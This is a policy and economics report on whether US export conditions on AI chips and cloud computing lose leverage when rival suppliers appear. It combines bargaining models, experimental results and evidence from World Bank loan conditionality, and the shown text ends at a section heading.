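# Whether conditions on AI chips and cloud access lose force when rival suppliers appear

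## Conditions on chips and cloud services, and what gives them force

Companies train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialised chips, and a few American firms, Nvidia above all, design most of the best ones. Some AI developers own their chips, while others rent computing power over the internet from cloud providers, which run data centres. Governments and suppliers attach conditions to both kinds of access. A buyer may have to identify its own customers, report how much computing power it sells and to whom, or keep the chips in the country where the seller shipped them. A buyer with no other supplier has good reason to accept. It is less clear what happens when another supplier offers comparable chips or computing power without the condition. Development lenders, arms exporters and reactor builders have all faced this situation before.

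A buyer under investigation can lose its chip supplier, as Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, did. Megaspeed sells computing power to Chinese companies from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US agencies are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China, which US export rules forbid. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. This is a heavy penalty for a business that rents out Nvidia chips, but it would be much lighter if a second manufacturer sold equally good chips and did not ask who was using them.

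### Terms

Conditionality means making a loan, sale or service depend on the recipient doing or not doing something. Leverage is the supplier's ability to make the buyer accept and keep to a condition because the buyer would lose by going without the supply. How much the buyer would lose depends on its outside option, which is what it would get from the best alternative if it refused the deal. The value of that option depends on delivery and software as well as price. A cheap chip is a poor outside option if it arrives a year late or may never arrive, and so is a fast chip if the buyer's engineers must rewrite their software to use it.

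In this report, a rival supplier is one that offers the same good without imposing the condition. A second American chip maker that competes with Nvidia does not count, because both companies work under the same export rules and a buyer cannot escape those rules by switching.

Meeting a condition also burdens the buyer, whether through expense, delay, lost secrecy or customers turned away. Suppose a data-centre operator values a shipment of American chips, net of the price, at 100 and its best alternative at 60. It will accept conditions that impose a burden of up to 40. If a rival supplier improves the alternative to 85, the limit drops to 15, even though the American chips are as good as before. These figures are invented and the real ones are hard to measure, but the example shows why leverage depends on the gap between the two offers.

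Compliance means doing what the condition requires after signing the deal, not just agreeing to it. For example, an operator may promise to identify every customer but then accept the names customers give without checking them.

### Who sets the conditions

Governments set conditions mainly through export licences, which permit the shipment of a controlled item and can impose duties on the buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the newest (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Under the terms published in the Federal Register, total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the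 United States. The recipient must also check who its customers are, through "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures, so that no barred party can use the chips remotely.

A chip maker can set its own conditions through the sales contract or by refusing to sell, as Nvidia did when it put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. Export law gives it a reason to check its buyers closely. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS holds that an older licence requirement already applies where a Chinese company remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power, so supplying such a data centre without a licence may break the rules.

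A cloud provider sets conditions through its terms of service, the contract a customer accepts on opening an account. It has more control over its customer than a chip maker does, because it can suspend an account the same day, while a chip maker's leverage after delivery depends largely on the buyer wanting more chips. But a cloud customer has no hardware to write off if it moves, so switching to a rival may be easier for it than for a company that has just filled a building with servers.

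In practice, BIS imposes a duty on the exporter, the exporter demands information from the data centre, and the data centre has to question its customers. Each requirement has force only if the party imposing it has something to withhold from the next.

### Why US rules reach chips made abroad

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a chip can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. US export law still covers it under the foreign direct product rule. BIS uses this rule to claim jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if its maker produced it directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was itself produced that way. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes how an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, falls under US control because an American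 company designed the item, the design software or the factory's machines.

US rules also continue to apply to a Taiwanese-made AI chip after a foreign company builds it into a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The foreign direct product rule extends the American conditions to goods made abroad. It also limits the number of suppliers who could lawfully sell without those conditions, which weakens the buyer's outside option. Advanced chip factories outside China generally rely on some American machines or design software, so a chip designer in Europe or Korea that uses such a factory may need the same US licences as Nvidia. To supply AI chips free of the conditions, a company needs a production chain outside the reach of US law or a willingness to break that law.

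### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, US controls mainly covered the physical movement of chips. A Chinese company could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared free to rent time on them in a third country, which lawyers call remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres to sell computing power into China.

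BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An interim final rule binds at once, and the agency collects comments afterwards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this one took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

Its main provision requires exporters to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of computing performance. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that operate as one pool, so splitting the work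 between sites does not avoid the requirement.

The unit is total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The official wording, in a copy from Gomsa (2026), a publisher of customs texts, includes an example. A chip has a TPP of 4,800 if it performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8) or 300 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts. The calculation leaves out the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

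Twelve million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 TPP per chip, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The number is smaller for the newer B200. IFP (2026), a Washington think tank, estimates that each H200 made for China displaces about three quarters of a B200, and that this three quarters has 1.7 times the performance of the H200. One B200 therefore has the performance of about 2.3 H200s, so around 330 B200s reach the threshold. Because BIS fixed the limit in TPP, the number of chips it allows will keep falling as chips improve.

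This is a small quantity by industry standards. IFP cites reports that Chinese entities had ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule repeals, would have let exporters ship a single buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new figure. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore predicts that the new threshold will cover more companies, though a yearly shipping allowance and a cap on computing access are not quite comparable.

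The licence duty continues after delivery. If a data centre later begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whichever company holds the chips needs a licence, even if it did not help import them. Holland & Knight point out that the word "for" extends the duty to a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains AI models on behalf of a company that is. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products for an online shop, provided the exporter files a report.

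These conditions work only if someone knows who the customers are, so they depend heavily on the know-your-customer duty. Exporters must obtain information about the checks that a foreign data centre makes, including whether anyone in China or another listed country owns or controls its customers, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. The presumption also gives the seller its own reason to press the buyer for information, which BIS could hardly do itself at every data centre in the world.

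Under a separate provision, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips, whatever their use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS's summary names only these five countries, but Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved entities. When BIS reviews an application for one of the five, it considers how well the country's own export controls work and how far its government cooperates on enforcement, so a private company's access to chips depends partly on its host government's conduct. BIS adds that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

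The rule also makes it harder for chip designers from China, the five countries and a number of others to have advanced chips made in foreign factories without US approval. In bargaining terms, this part of the rule affects the buyer's outside option, because it hinders companies that might otherwise become alternative suppliers.

Finally, the November 2026 rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the Diffusion Rule required licences worldwide, exempted 18 allies and partners, and capped how much computing power many other countries could readily import. It also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Certain companies could build data centres abroad under a single authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips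 in the United States and allied or partner countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the repeal removed conditions that had never been tested. The worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips stays in place.

There are two reasons to doubt how much force the new conditions have, one of which is legal. BIS had previously advised that merely providing computing power fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without it. An operator that expects a court to strike down a condition has less reason to spend money complying with it.

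The penalty is also in doubt. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale note that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift. That leaves a threat to withhold later chips, which is only as strong as the operator's future need for American ones.

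### Security conditions and safety conditions

Nearly all the conditions described so far, and most of those in force on chips and cloud computing, are security conditions, which aim to keep chips, computing power or model weights from a named adversary. Safety conditions, most of which are still proposals, aim to reduce harm from the AI systems themselves, for example by requiring a developer to test a model before release or to report a large training run.

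The November rule shows the difference. BIS justifies it partly by the danger that advanced models could help adversaries develop weapons or mount cyberattacks, and safety conditions might address those harms too. But the rule's duties depend on who the user is. A company with no ties to a listed country can rent far more than 12 million TPP in a foreign data centre and train a dangerous model there, and the rule does not require it to test the model or tell anyone about it. The same tool could serve either purpose, because a data centre that runs security checks on who rents large amounts of computing power and records the results already has part of the information a safety regulator would want.

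### Three ways to lose force

When a rival supplier appears, a condition can lose force in three ways, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The supplier may weaken its condition. In the example above, the rival lowered the highest cost the buyer would accept from 40 to 15, so a supplier whose condition costs the buyer 30 can keep the sale by reducing that cost to 15. With chips, this might mean a higher threshold, a new exemption or a longer deadline. Weaker terms are fairly easy to observe because they appear in published rules and contracts, but their cause is harder to identify. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. Some of those protests could have come from fear of losing buyers to a rival, or from dislike of paperwork and caps.

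A buyer may also accept the same terms but do less to meet them. It might check its customers carelessly because it expects that the supplier will not cut it off, and that it could manage if the supplier did. This is harder to see from outside than a change in the terms. High compliance does not prove that the supplier has leverage, since nearly everyone will comply if the supplier has already reduced its demands to almost nothing.

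The buyer can also leave and take its business to the rival. It then disappears from the compliance records, so the remaining customers can look more compliant than before. How much the supplier loses depends on the kind of condition. If a data centre refuses to screen its customers and buys Chinese chips instead, the American seller loses a sale and some influence, but no American chips reach China through that data centre, so the security condition still serves part of its purpose. A safety condition achieves nothing if a developer moves to another cloud to avoid testing its model, because the developer trains the model anyway.

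## Bargaining theory and laboratory tests

### The costliest condition a buyer will accept

The gap between the supplier's offer and the buyer's best alternative limits the burden the buyer will accept. To write this gap as a formula, let A be a data-centre operator's net gain from the supplier's chips before it meets any conditions, let B be its net gain from a rival's chips, and let the value of going without chips be zero.

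If B is negative, the rival makes no difference, since nobody takes an offer that is worse than having no chips. The costliest condition the operator will accept is therefore

c* = A − max(B, 0)

where max(B, 0) means the larger of B and zero.

To work out B, let v be what the rival's chips would be worth to the operator once they were running, p their price, q the chance that they arrive, and s the cost of switching to them, such as the cost of rewriting software. Then

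B = q(v − p) − s

This assumes that the operator pays for the chips only on delivery but spends s whether or not they arrive, because it has to prepare for them in advance. A long delay has the same effect as a lower v.

Suppose A = 100, v = 90, p = 30 and s = 20. If the rival's chips arrive, the operator gains 60 after paying for them. With q = 0.3, the operator can expect 18 from the rival and must spend 20 to switch, so B = −2 and c* stays at 100, as if the rival did not exist. With q = 0.9, it can expect 54, so B = 34 and c* falls to 66.

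In this example, the rival starts to matter when q passes one third. After that, every ten percentage points of extra reliability lower c* by 6, until it reaches 60 for a rival that always delivers. A price cut does little for a supplier that rarely delivers. If the rival gave its chips away but delivered only three times in ten, B would be 7 and c* would be 93. A condition that costs the operator 30 therefore survives in every case, while one that costs 80 fails once the rival delivers more than two times in three.

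### What the two sides would agree

The formula gives the most a supplier could ask for, which may be more than it gets. Suppose that the two sides bargain over how heavy the condition will be, and that each unit of burden on the buyer is worth one unit to the supplier. They are then dividing a total of 100. (Real conditions are rarely so neat. Some cost the buyer a great deal and do little for the supplier.)

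A supplier that can make one final offer will ask for c*. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the theory, leaves such cases aside because they give all the bargaining power to whoever makes the offer. A government that publishes an export rule is in nearly this position, although it may have to rewrite the rule if buyers refuse.

When both sides can make offers, economists usually start from a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. The two players take turns to propose a division of a fixed sum, and every refusal costs time. Let δ, a number below one, be the value today of one unit received a round later. If the proposer takes a share x, the other player could refuse, make the next proposal and take x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and has no reason to offer more. This gives x = 1 − δx, or

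x = 1/(1 + δ)

With δ = 0.9 the proposer gets about 53%. As the gap between offers shrinks, δ approaches one and each side gets half.

In the next case, the buyer can leave for the rival after refusing an offer. The model rules out bluffing because it assumes that players ignore threats that would hurt whoever carried them out. If the supplier is already offering the buyer 50, a threat to leave for a rival worth 34 changes nothing. If the rival is worth 60, the supplier has to give the buyer 60, but no more. Economists call this the outside option principle, and the resulting division "deal-me-out".

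An older method, "split the difference", gives a different answer. It first credits each side with what it could get elsewhere, then divides the rest equally. If the deal is worth 100 and the buyer's alternative is worth 34, the buyer gets 34 plus half of the remaining 66, or 67, so even a mediocre rival supplier improves the buyer's terms. The table shows how much of a burden each approach predicts the condition will impose, assuming that the supplier gets nothing if the buyer leaves.

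| Value of the rival to the buyer | Supplier makes one final offer (c*) | Alternating offers | Split the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below zero | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 34 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Under alternating offers, a rival can grow from nothing to a real business without changing the terms, and only then do improvements in its offer begin to change them one for one. Anyone who looked at the terms during the early period would wrongly conclude that competition did not matter. The split-the-difference rule predicts that the terms soften gradually from the day the rival becomes worth using.

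Which prediction applies depends partly on how talks can fail. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared a model in which players settle because they are impatient with one in which they settle because the talks might break down. If the buyer can only reach the rival by choosing to leave, the outside option principle holds. But if an outside event could end the talks and force the buyer to turn to the rival, the rival's offer affects every deal, including deals much better for the buyer than that offer.

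Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein show how to combine the two. If breakdown arrives at a rate λ, the player discounts the future at a rate ρ, and breakdown would leave it with b, then the starting point for the bargain is

λb/(λ + ρ)

With b = 34 and λ equal to ρ, the buyer starts from 17. If the supplier is equally patient and gets nothing after a breakdown, the two split the remaining 83 evenly, and the burden of the condition falls from 50 to 41.5. A chip buyer might face this risk of breakdown if a government could ban sales to its country without warning. The weaker rival then improves the buyer's terms because everyone knows the buyer may be forced to turn to it.

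An impatient buyer accepts harsher conditions, but a rival offer of modest value is enough to soften them. In Rubinstein's model, when offers follow each other quickly, the players divide the total in inverse proportion to their discount rates. If the total is 100, a buyer three times as impatient as the supplier gets only 25 and bears a condition with a burden of 75. A rival offer worth 34 is better for that buyer than the supplier's deal, and its arrival reduces the burden to 66.

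These results depend on the details of the model. In the standard model, a player must hear another offer before leaving. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that if a player can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses that player's offer, as in a quick deal over the telephone, the model has several solutions, and the threat to leave is believed in only some of them. They also call it "worrying" that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options with a somewhat different model.

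### Laboratory tests

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions against each other. The conventional method treats the outside option as the starting point for the bargain. The strategic analysis, based on players' best strategies, predicts that the option has no effect on the final deal unless the player would in fact go elsewhere. The strategic prediction performed well against the conventional one.

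Later experiments gave the theory less support. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options together with the cost of delay, the chance of breakdown and who moved first. The data largely refuted the theory's exact predictions, and players without an outside option demanded more than it predicted. But behaviour did shift in the predicted direction. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, estimated the shift at 48% to 88% of the predicted amount, depending on the measure.

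Anbarci and Feltovich ran an experiment with 176 people at the University of Aberdeen. In each round, pairs bargained over £10. Before that, each person spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, earning 15 pence a string. These earnings, which they would keep if the pair failed to agree, served as their outside option. In one version, both players simultaneously named a single demand and got only their outside options if the demands added up to more than £10. In the other, they exchanged offers freely for two minutes.

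Standard theory for these games is split the difference. If a player's fallback rises by £1, the player should get 50 pence more, and if the other player's fallback rises by £1, 50 pence less. Anbarci and Feltovich added the two effects together, so full use of bargaining power scores 1 and none scores 0. The scores for pairs that reached agreement were:

| | Single demands | Free exchange of offers |
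|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above £5 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| One fallback above £5 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Only the score of 0.87 was statistically compatible with full use. Deal-me-out would predict a score of 0 in the top row, where an equal split beats both fallbacks, and 1 in the bottom row. The results lie between the two theories, with a weak alternative having some effect but less than a strong one. These games did not test deal-me-out cleanly, because a player received the fallback when talks failed or time ran out, which is closer to a breakdown than to a buyer choosing another supplier.

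The response seems to have been muted because people are drawn to an equal split. In the free-exchange game, 42% of agreements were exactly equal when neither fallback exceeded £5, compared with 8% when one did. In a 1982 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, some players bargaining face to face accepted half even though they could have had about 80% by refusing. A negotiation over customer checks or reporting duties has no obvious halfway point, so a weak rival may have more influence there than it did in Aberdeen.

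Binmore, Morgan and colleagues (1991) argued in *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* that people use familiar rules of thumb, such as equal division, until these stop working well, and then adopt rules that take better account of who holds the stronger position. On this view, experienced chip buyers should behave more as the theory predicts than students in their first hour of bargaining do.

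In *Gaming with Fairness*, a review of alternating-offer experiments, Zwick and Mak found that the source of an advantage affects how far people exploit it. In one experiment, the sum shrank at different rates for the two players. In theory, the more patient player should have received 91% when moving first, but the average final offers ranked the conditions in the opposite order from the theoretical prediction, and a model of equal payoffs was much more accurate. In another experiment, players divided 30 Israeli shekels and paid a fixed charge for every round of talks, 0.1 shekels for one player and 2.5 for the other. The player with the low charge learned to take nearly everything, as predicted. An operator with a finished but empty data centre pays something like a fixed charge every month, which may be a more obvious weakness, and easier for a supplier to exploit, than a general preference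 for getting chips sooner.

The review also describes an experiment relevant to bluffing, in which Eythan Weg and Rami Zwick had pairs divide $20, with each round of delay costing one player $2 and the other 10 cents. In half of the games a player could quit, which left both with nothing and still owing their delay charges. Quitting made no financial sense, so in theory the option should have had no effect. Yet by the third time people played, low-cost players who moved first won at least 80% of the money in 59% of the games without the option and in none of the games with it. High-cost players used the option only 4 times in 108 games. A supplier may likewise soften its terms because a buyer talks of leaving, even if the rival's offer is worse for the buyer than going without.

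Real suppliers also know less than these players did. In the Aberdeen experiment, everyone saw both fallbacks on a screen, but a chip supplier has to guess how likely the rival is to deliver and how much switching would cost. The buyer has a reason to exaggerate the rival's chances of delivering and understate the cost of switching.

In most of these experiments, the alternative already existed when bargaining began. A buyer may have to create it, for instance by paying engineers to make its software run on a second kind of chip. Morita and Servátka (2014) tested what happens when one side in a trading relationship invests in its outside option. In theory, the investment should benefit that side by strengthening its bargaining position, but their results broadly supported the concern that the other side may see it as opportunism and become less generous. A chip company might respond in the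 same way to a customer that prepares to use a competitor's chips, although a company with shareholders is less free to act on resentment than a person in a laboratory.

### The supplier's alternatives

So far the supplier has had only one possible buyer. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein consider a seller with one item and two buyers who each value it at 1. If one buyer were about to pay less than 1, the other could offer slightly more, so the only stable price is 1 and the seller takes the whole gain. The Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the three could arrive, produces a less extreme split. The seller gets two thirds, compared with half when there is only one buyer. The seller's exact share depends on the rules of the bargaining, such as whether both buyers hear each offer, but a second buyer helps the seller under either method.

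A queue of buyers gives a supplier the same advantage. Suppose a supplier earns 40 from a sale, but could earn 38 by selling the same chips to the next buyer in line. Refusing the first buyer costs it 2, so if it values the condition at 10, it will insist on it. Without a queue, refusing would cost the full 40, and the supplier would drop the condition to save the sale. How much Nvidia lost by putting Megaspeed on its no-sell list depended on whether someone else would buy the same chips.

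A supplier trying to win market share is in an even weaker position, because losing a sale today may also mean losing later ones if the customer writes its software for a competitor's chips and stays with them. Such a supplier could rationally refuse to enforce a condition even when the profit on the first order is small.

A rival's arrival can weaken the supplier both by improving the buyer's alternative and by taking other buyers out of the queue. While the queue remains long, the supplier may be able to keep its terms even as individual buyers leave. Falling sales to one country are therefore a poor guide to the supplier's leverage if it can sell the same chips elsewhere. Statistics on development loans can be used to check whether lenders ask for less when they face competition.

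### After the chips arrive

Whether a buyer complies after signing depends on what the supplier can still take away. Let F be the value to the buyer of everything the supplier could still withhold, B′ the value of the best replacement for it, and d the chance that the supplier detects a breach and responds by cutting the buyer off. A buyer that cares only about its own gain will keep meeting a condition if the remaining cost of doing so is no more than

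d × (F − max(B′, 0))

In a simple example, chips are useful for four years and worth 25 a year to their operator. If the operator rents them and pays as it goes, it still has 75 to lose after one year. If it owns them, the supplier can no longer take them away and can withhold only things like spare parts and the next order, worth, say, 20. If a breach has an even chance of being detected and leading to a cut-off, the expected loss from a breach is 37.5 for the renter and 10 for the owner. If the remaining cost of compliance is 15, the renter complies and the owner stops, even though both signed the same terms.

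Suppose a rival offers the renter a replacement worth 50 for the remaining three years. The renter now has only 25 to lose, so it will give up no more than 12.5 to comply. It also stops complying, even though the terms are the same and it has not switched suppliers. A continuing service gives longer-lasting leverage than a durable good, but only while the customer would find it hard to replace. Evidence on borrowers' compliance can show whether this happens in practice.

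Whether a customer rents or owns its chips also affects any later dispute over the terms. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that when wages are bargained over during a strike, the starting point is what each side receives while the strike lasts. A cloud provider can suspend a customer's account during a dispute, so the customer receives nothing until they settle. An operator that owns its chips can keep earning from them, so it is under less pressure to settle. For the same reason, a supplier that delivers in instalments keeps more leverage than one that ships everything at once.

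Buyers sometimes keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, modelled people who want to keep their word but find it hard to resist temptation. In their experiment, a version of deal-me-out that limited the temptation to cheat predicted informal agreements best. A light condition may therefore hold without much policing, but a heavy one that the supplier cannot check is likely to fail even if the buyer meant to honour it.

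### Whether a threat to cut off supply is believable

The calculation of what a buyer stands to lose assumes that the supplier would really cut the buyer off. When the supplier has a rival, it is less likely to do so, because a cutoff achieves less.

Suppose that a buyer's breach causes harm h, as the supplier sees it, and that ending supply would cost the supplier m in lost business. If the buyer has nowhere else to go, cutting it off prevents all of the harm. If a rival can replace a share k of the supply and the harm continues in proportion, cutting it off prevents only (1 − k)h. The threat is worth carrying out if

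(1 − k)h > m

With h = 50 and m = 30, a supplier without rivals will cut off the buyer, because it gives up 30 to prevent harm of 50. Once a rival can replace half of the supply, the supplier would still give up 30 but prevent only 25. It then has no reason to act, and a buyer that knows this can ignore the warning. The threat is also smaller, because the buyer would lose less from a cut-off.

The share k can be high for a safety condition but close to zero for a security condition, which still serves part of its purpose when the buyer switches to another supplier's chips.

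A supplier with many customers has another reason to carry out a cut-off, since punishing one customer may deter the others from breaking its conditions. If that deterrent effect is worth 10 in the example, the supplier gains 35 from the cut-off and loses 30, so the threat becomes believable again. The effect is weaker if the other customers can also move to the rival, because a cut-off would hurt them less.

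Suppliers could also try to restrict their own future choices. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein define a commitment as a limit on someone's later actions that they cannot undo, and, like the economist Thomas Schelling, they think genuine commitments are hard to make. An export rule commits Nvidia strongly, because selling without a required licence would break the law, but it commits the US government only weakly, because the government can rewrite the rule. BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule just four months after issuing it, so buyers can reasonably wonder whether a later rule will last longer.

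Penalties for backing down do not remove the problem. In a model by Vincent Crawford, which the survey also describes, both sides announce demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Sometimes neither does, and they miss a deal that would have benefited both. Increasing the penalty does not necessarily make this less likely. A government that stakes its reputation on a condition may persuade some buyers to accept it, but it may also refuse sales that it would have preferred to make on easier terms.

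## Statistical studies of whether lenders ask for less

The World Bank, a development lender, has routinely attached policy conditions to its loans since the early 1980s. A borrower may have to sell a state company, cut its deficit or publish its accounts. China, which became a major lender after 2000, does not ask for such reforms, although its loans have their own terms. It is therefore a rival supplier of loans, so economists can check whether the Bank asked for less where Chinese money was available.

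According to Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China's Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, China's lending grew from about $547 million in 2000 to around $70 billion in 2009, when it exceeded both American aid and the World Bank's lending. These sums include commercial loans from Chinese state institutions as well as aid.

### Counting conditions

The Bank keeps a database of the conditions it has negotiated since 1980. Some are prior actions, steps a government must take before the Bank's board approves the loan. Others are benchmarks, which mark a programme's progress but which the borrower can miss without losing the money. Researchers usually count the conditions on each project and average the counts for each country and year.

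The average number of conditions per project in Africa rose from 6.5 in 1980 to 36.5 in 1988. It stayed at 20 or more in almost every year until 2007, then dropped to 7.6 by 2013. That drop came while Chinese lending was growing, but the Bank had also reformed its lending in the mid-2000s, so the trend alone is weak evidence of the effect of competition. A better test is whether conditions fell further in countries that received more Chinese money.

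A count of loan conditions gives each one the same weight, so Peru's 2002 agreement to privatise its electricity generation company adds as much to the total as Lesotho's 2001 agreement to release a monthly report on its budget. *Reassessing World Bank conditionality* (Winter et al., 2025) cites reviews by the Bank's own researchers, who concluded that stringency affects a borrower more than the number of conditions does. Stringency means how far a loan requires costly reforms that the Bank can verify, rather than vague changes of little consequence.

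### Hernandez's estimate for Africa

*Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (Hernandez 2017), which later work builds on, covers 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. Its main result is that countries with Chinese aid receive 15% fewer World Bank conditions for every percentage-point increase in that aid. A working paper of the same title (Hernandez 2015) contains the full calculations.

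Hernandez saw that competition could lead the Bank to ask for less, to keep the borrower, or for more, if Chinese loans threatened the borrower's ability to repay. In 2008, Chinese companies negotiated a deal with the Democratic Republic of the Congo worth $9.2 billion, at least 90% of the country's annual output. The older lenders could still withhold large-scale debt relief, and signing the deal would have disqualified the country from it. The government eventually cut the deal to $3 billion.

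To find out which reaction was more common, Hernandez compared the average number of conditions for each country in each year with China's aid commitments to that country the year before. The regression controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. It also controlled for income, growth, inflation, debt, democracy and how often the country voted with the United States at the United Nations.

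Although the study spans 34 years, its data on Chinese aid begin in 2000 and come from media reports, since China did not publish figures for each country. The main estimate for China uses only 126 observations, each covering one country in one year. It also leaves out seven of the 54 countries because the Bank's database has no conditions for them. One of the seven is Angola, the best-known African case of a borrower leaving. It turned down a programme from the Bank and the International Monetary Fund and took a $2 billion Chinese loan secured on oil.

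### What the 15% means

The percentage point in the headline result is one unit on a logarithmic scale, so it represents a rise in Chinese commitments to about 2.7 times their previous level. It is not a share of the borrower's income, total aid or anything else.

The 15% is doubtful too. Hernandez converts the table's figure for China, −0.153, into a percentage. But the table's notes call its entries marginal effects, which in this type of model normally measure numbers of conditions. Maroof reads the result that way, which would mean that 2.7 times as much Chinese aid is associated with 0.15 fewer conditions per project.

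Other entries in the tables support Maroof's reading. The figure for each extra policy field a loan covers is about 1.3. An extra field could easily add 1.3 conditions, but under Hernandez's conversion it would more than triple the total number of conditions. For French aid after 2000, the same conversion gives a 219% rise, while Maroof's reading gives just over one extra condition.

On a loan with 15 conditions, a drop of 0.15 is 1%. The arrival of Chinese aid could have mattered more than this suggests, because the step from no aid to some aid is large on a logarithmic scale. China committed an average of $47 million a year to each low-income African country. If Hernandez entered the amounts in single dollars, going from zero to $47 million covers 17.7 units, and a straight-line extrapolation gives 2.7 fewer conditions. If the amounts were in millions, the same step gives 0.6 fewer. Either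 way, most of the predicted effect comes from the first money to arrive, but this pattern results from using a logarithmic scale. Hernandez did not test the outside option principle's prediction that a rival has no effect until its offer passes some threshold.

The estimate is also somewhat fragile. It is statistically significant at the 5% level with all the control variables, but shrinks to −0.101 and is no longer significant when Hernandez keeps only the significant controls. It returns to about −0.15 when the same regression also includes Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), though with fewer than 100 observations.

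### Aid from the Gulf and the West

Kuwait and the UAE also lend without asking for policy reforms, so they should have a similar effect to China's. In Hernandez's data, the World Bank attached fewer conditions to loans for middle-income African countries when these two lenders gave more, but the effect appears only over the whole period from 1980, not from 2000 onwards. Hernandez suggests that the Gulf lenders had begun to coordinate with the Bank, and notes that the UAE started reporting its aid to the Western donors' committee in 2010.

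When Hernandez considers China and the Gulf lenders together, Kuwaiti aid is associated with more conditions, and the increase is about as large as the decrease associated with Chinese aid. A country that received average amounts from both would see no clear change. Hernandez suggests that Kuwait may finance sectors in which it does not compete with the Bank. The result could also be due to chance, since there are so few observations.

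Aid from Western governments mostly had no effect on the Bank's conditions. The exceptions were France and Britain after 2000, whose aid was associated with more conditions. Both are influential members of the Bank and have little reason to undercut it. They are alternative suppliers but not rivals, like a second American chip maker under the same export rules. The contrast with China supports Hernandez's interpretation, because if any outside money reduced a country's need for reform, Western aid should also have reduced the number of conditions.

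Hernandez expected middle-income countries to gain most from a rival lender, since they have more bargaining power to begin with. But for Chinese aid, only low-income countries received significantly fewer conditions. China committed about 30% more to the average low-income country than to the average middle-income one, which may have given the poorer borrowers a better alternative despite their weaker economies. That would be consistent with the bargaining models, in which a better outside option can help even an otherwise weak buyer. However, Hernandez proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

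### Whether Chinese aid caused the reduction

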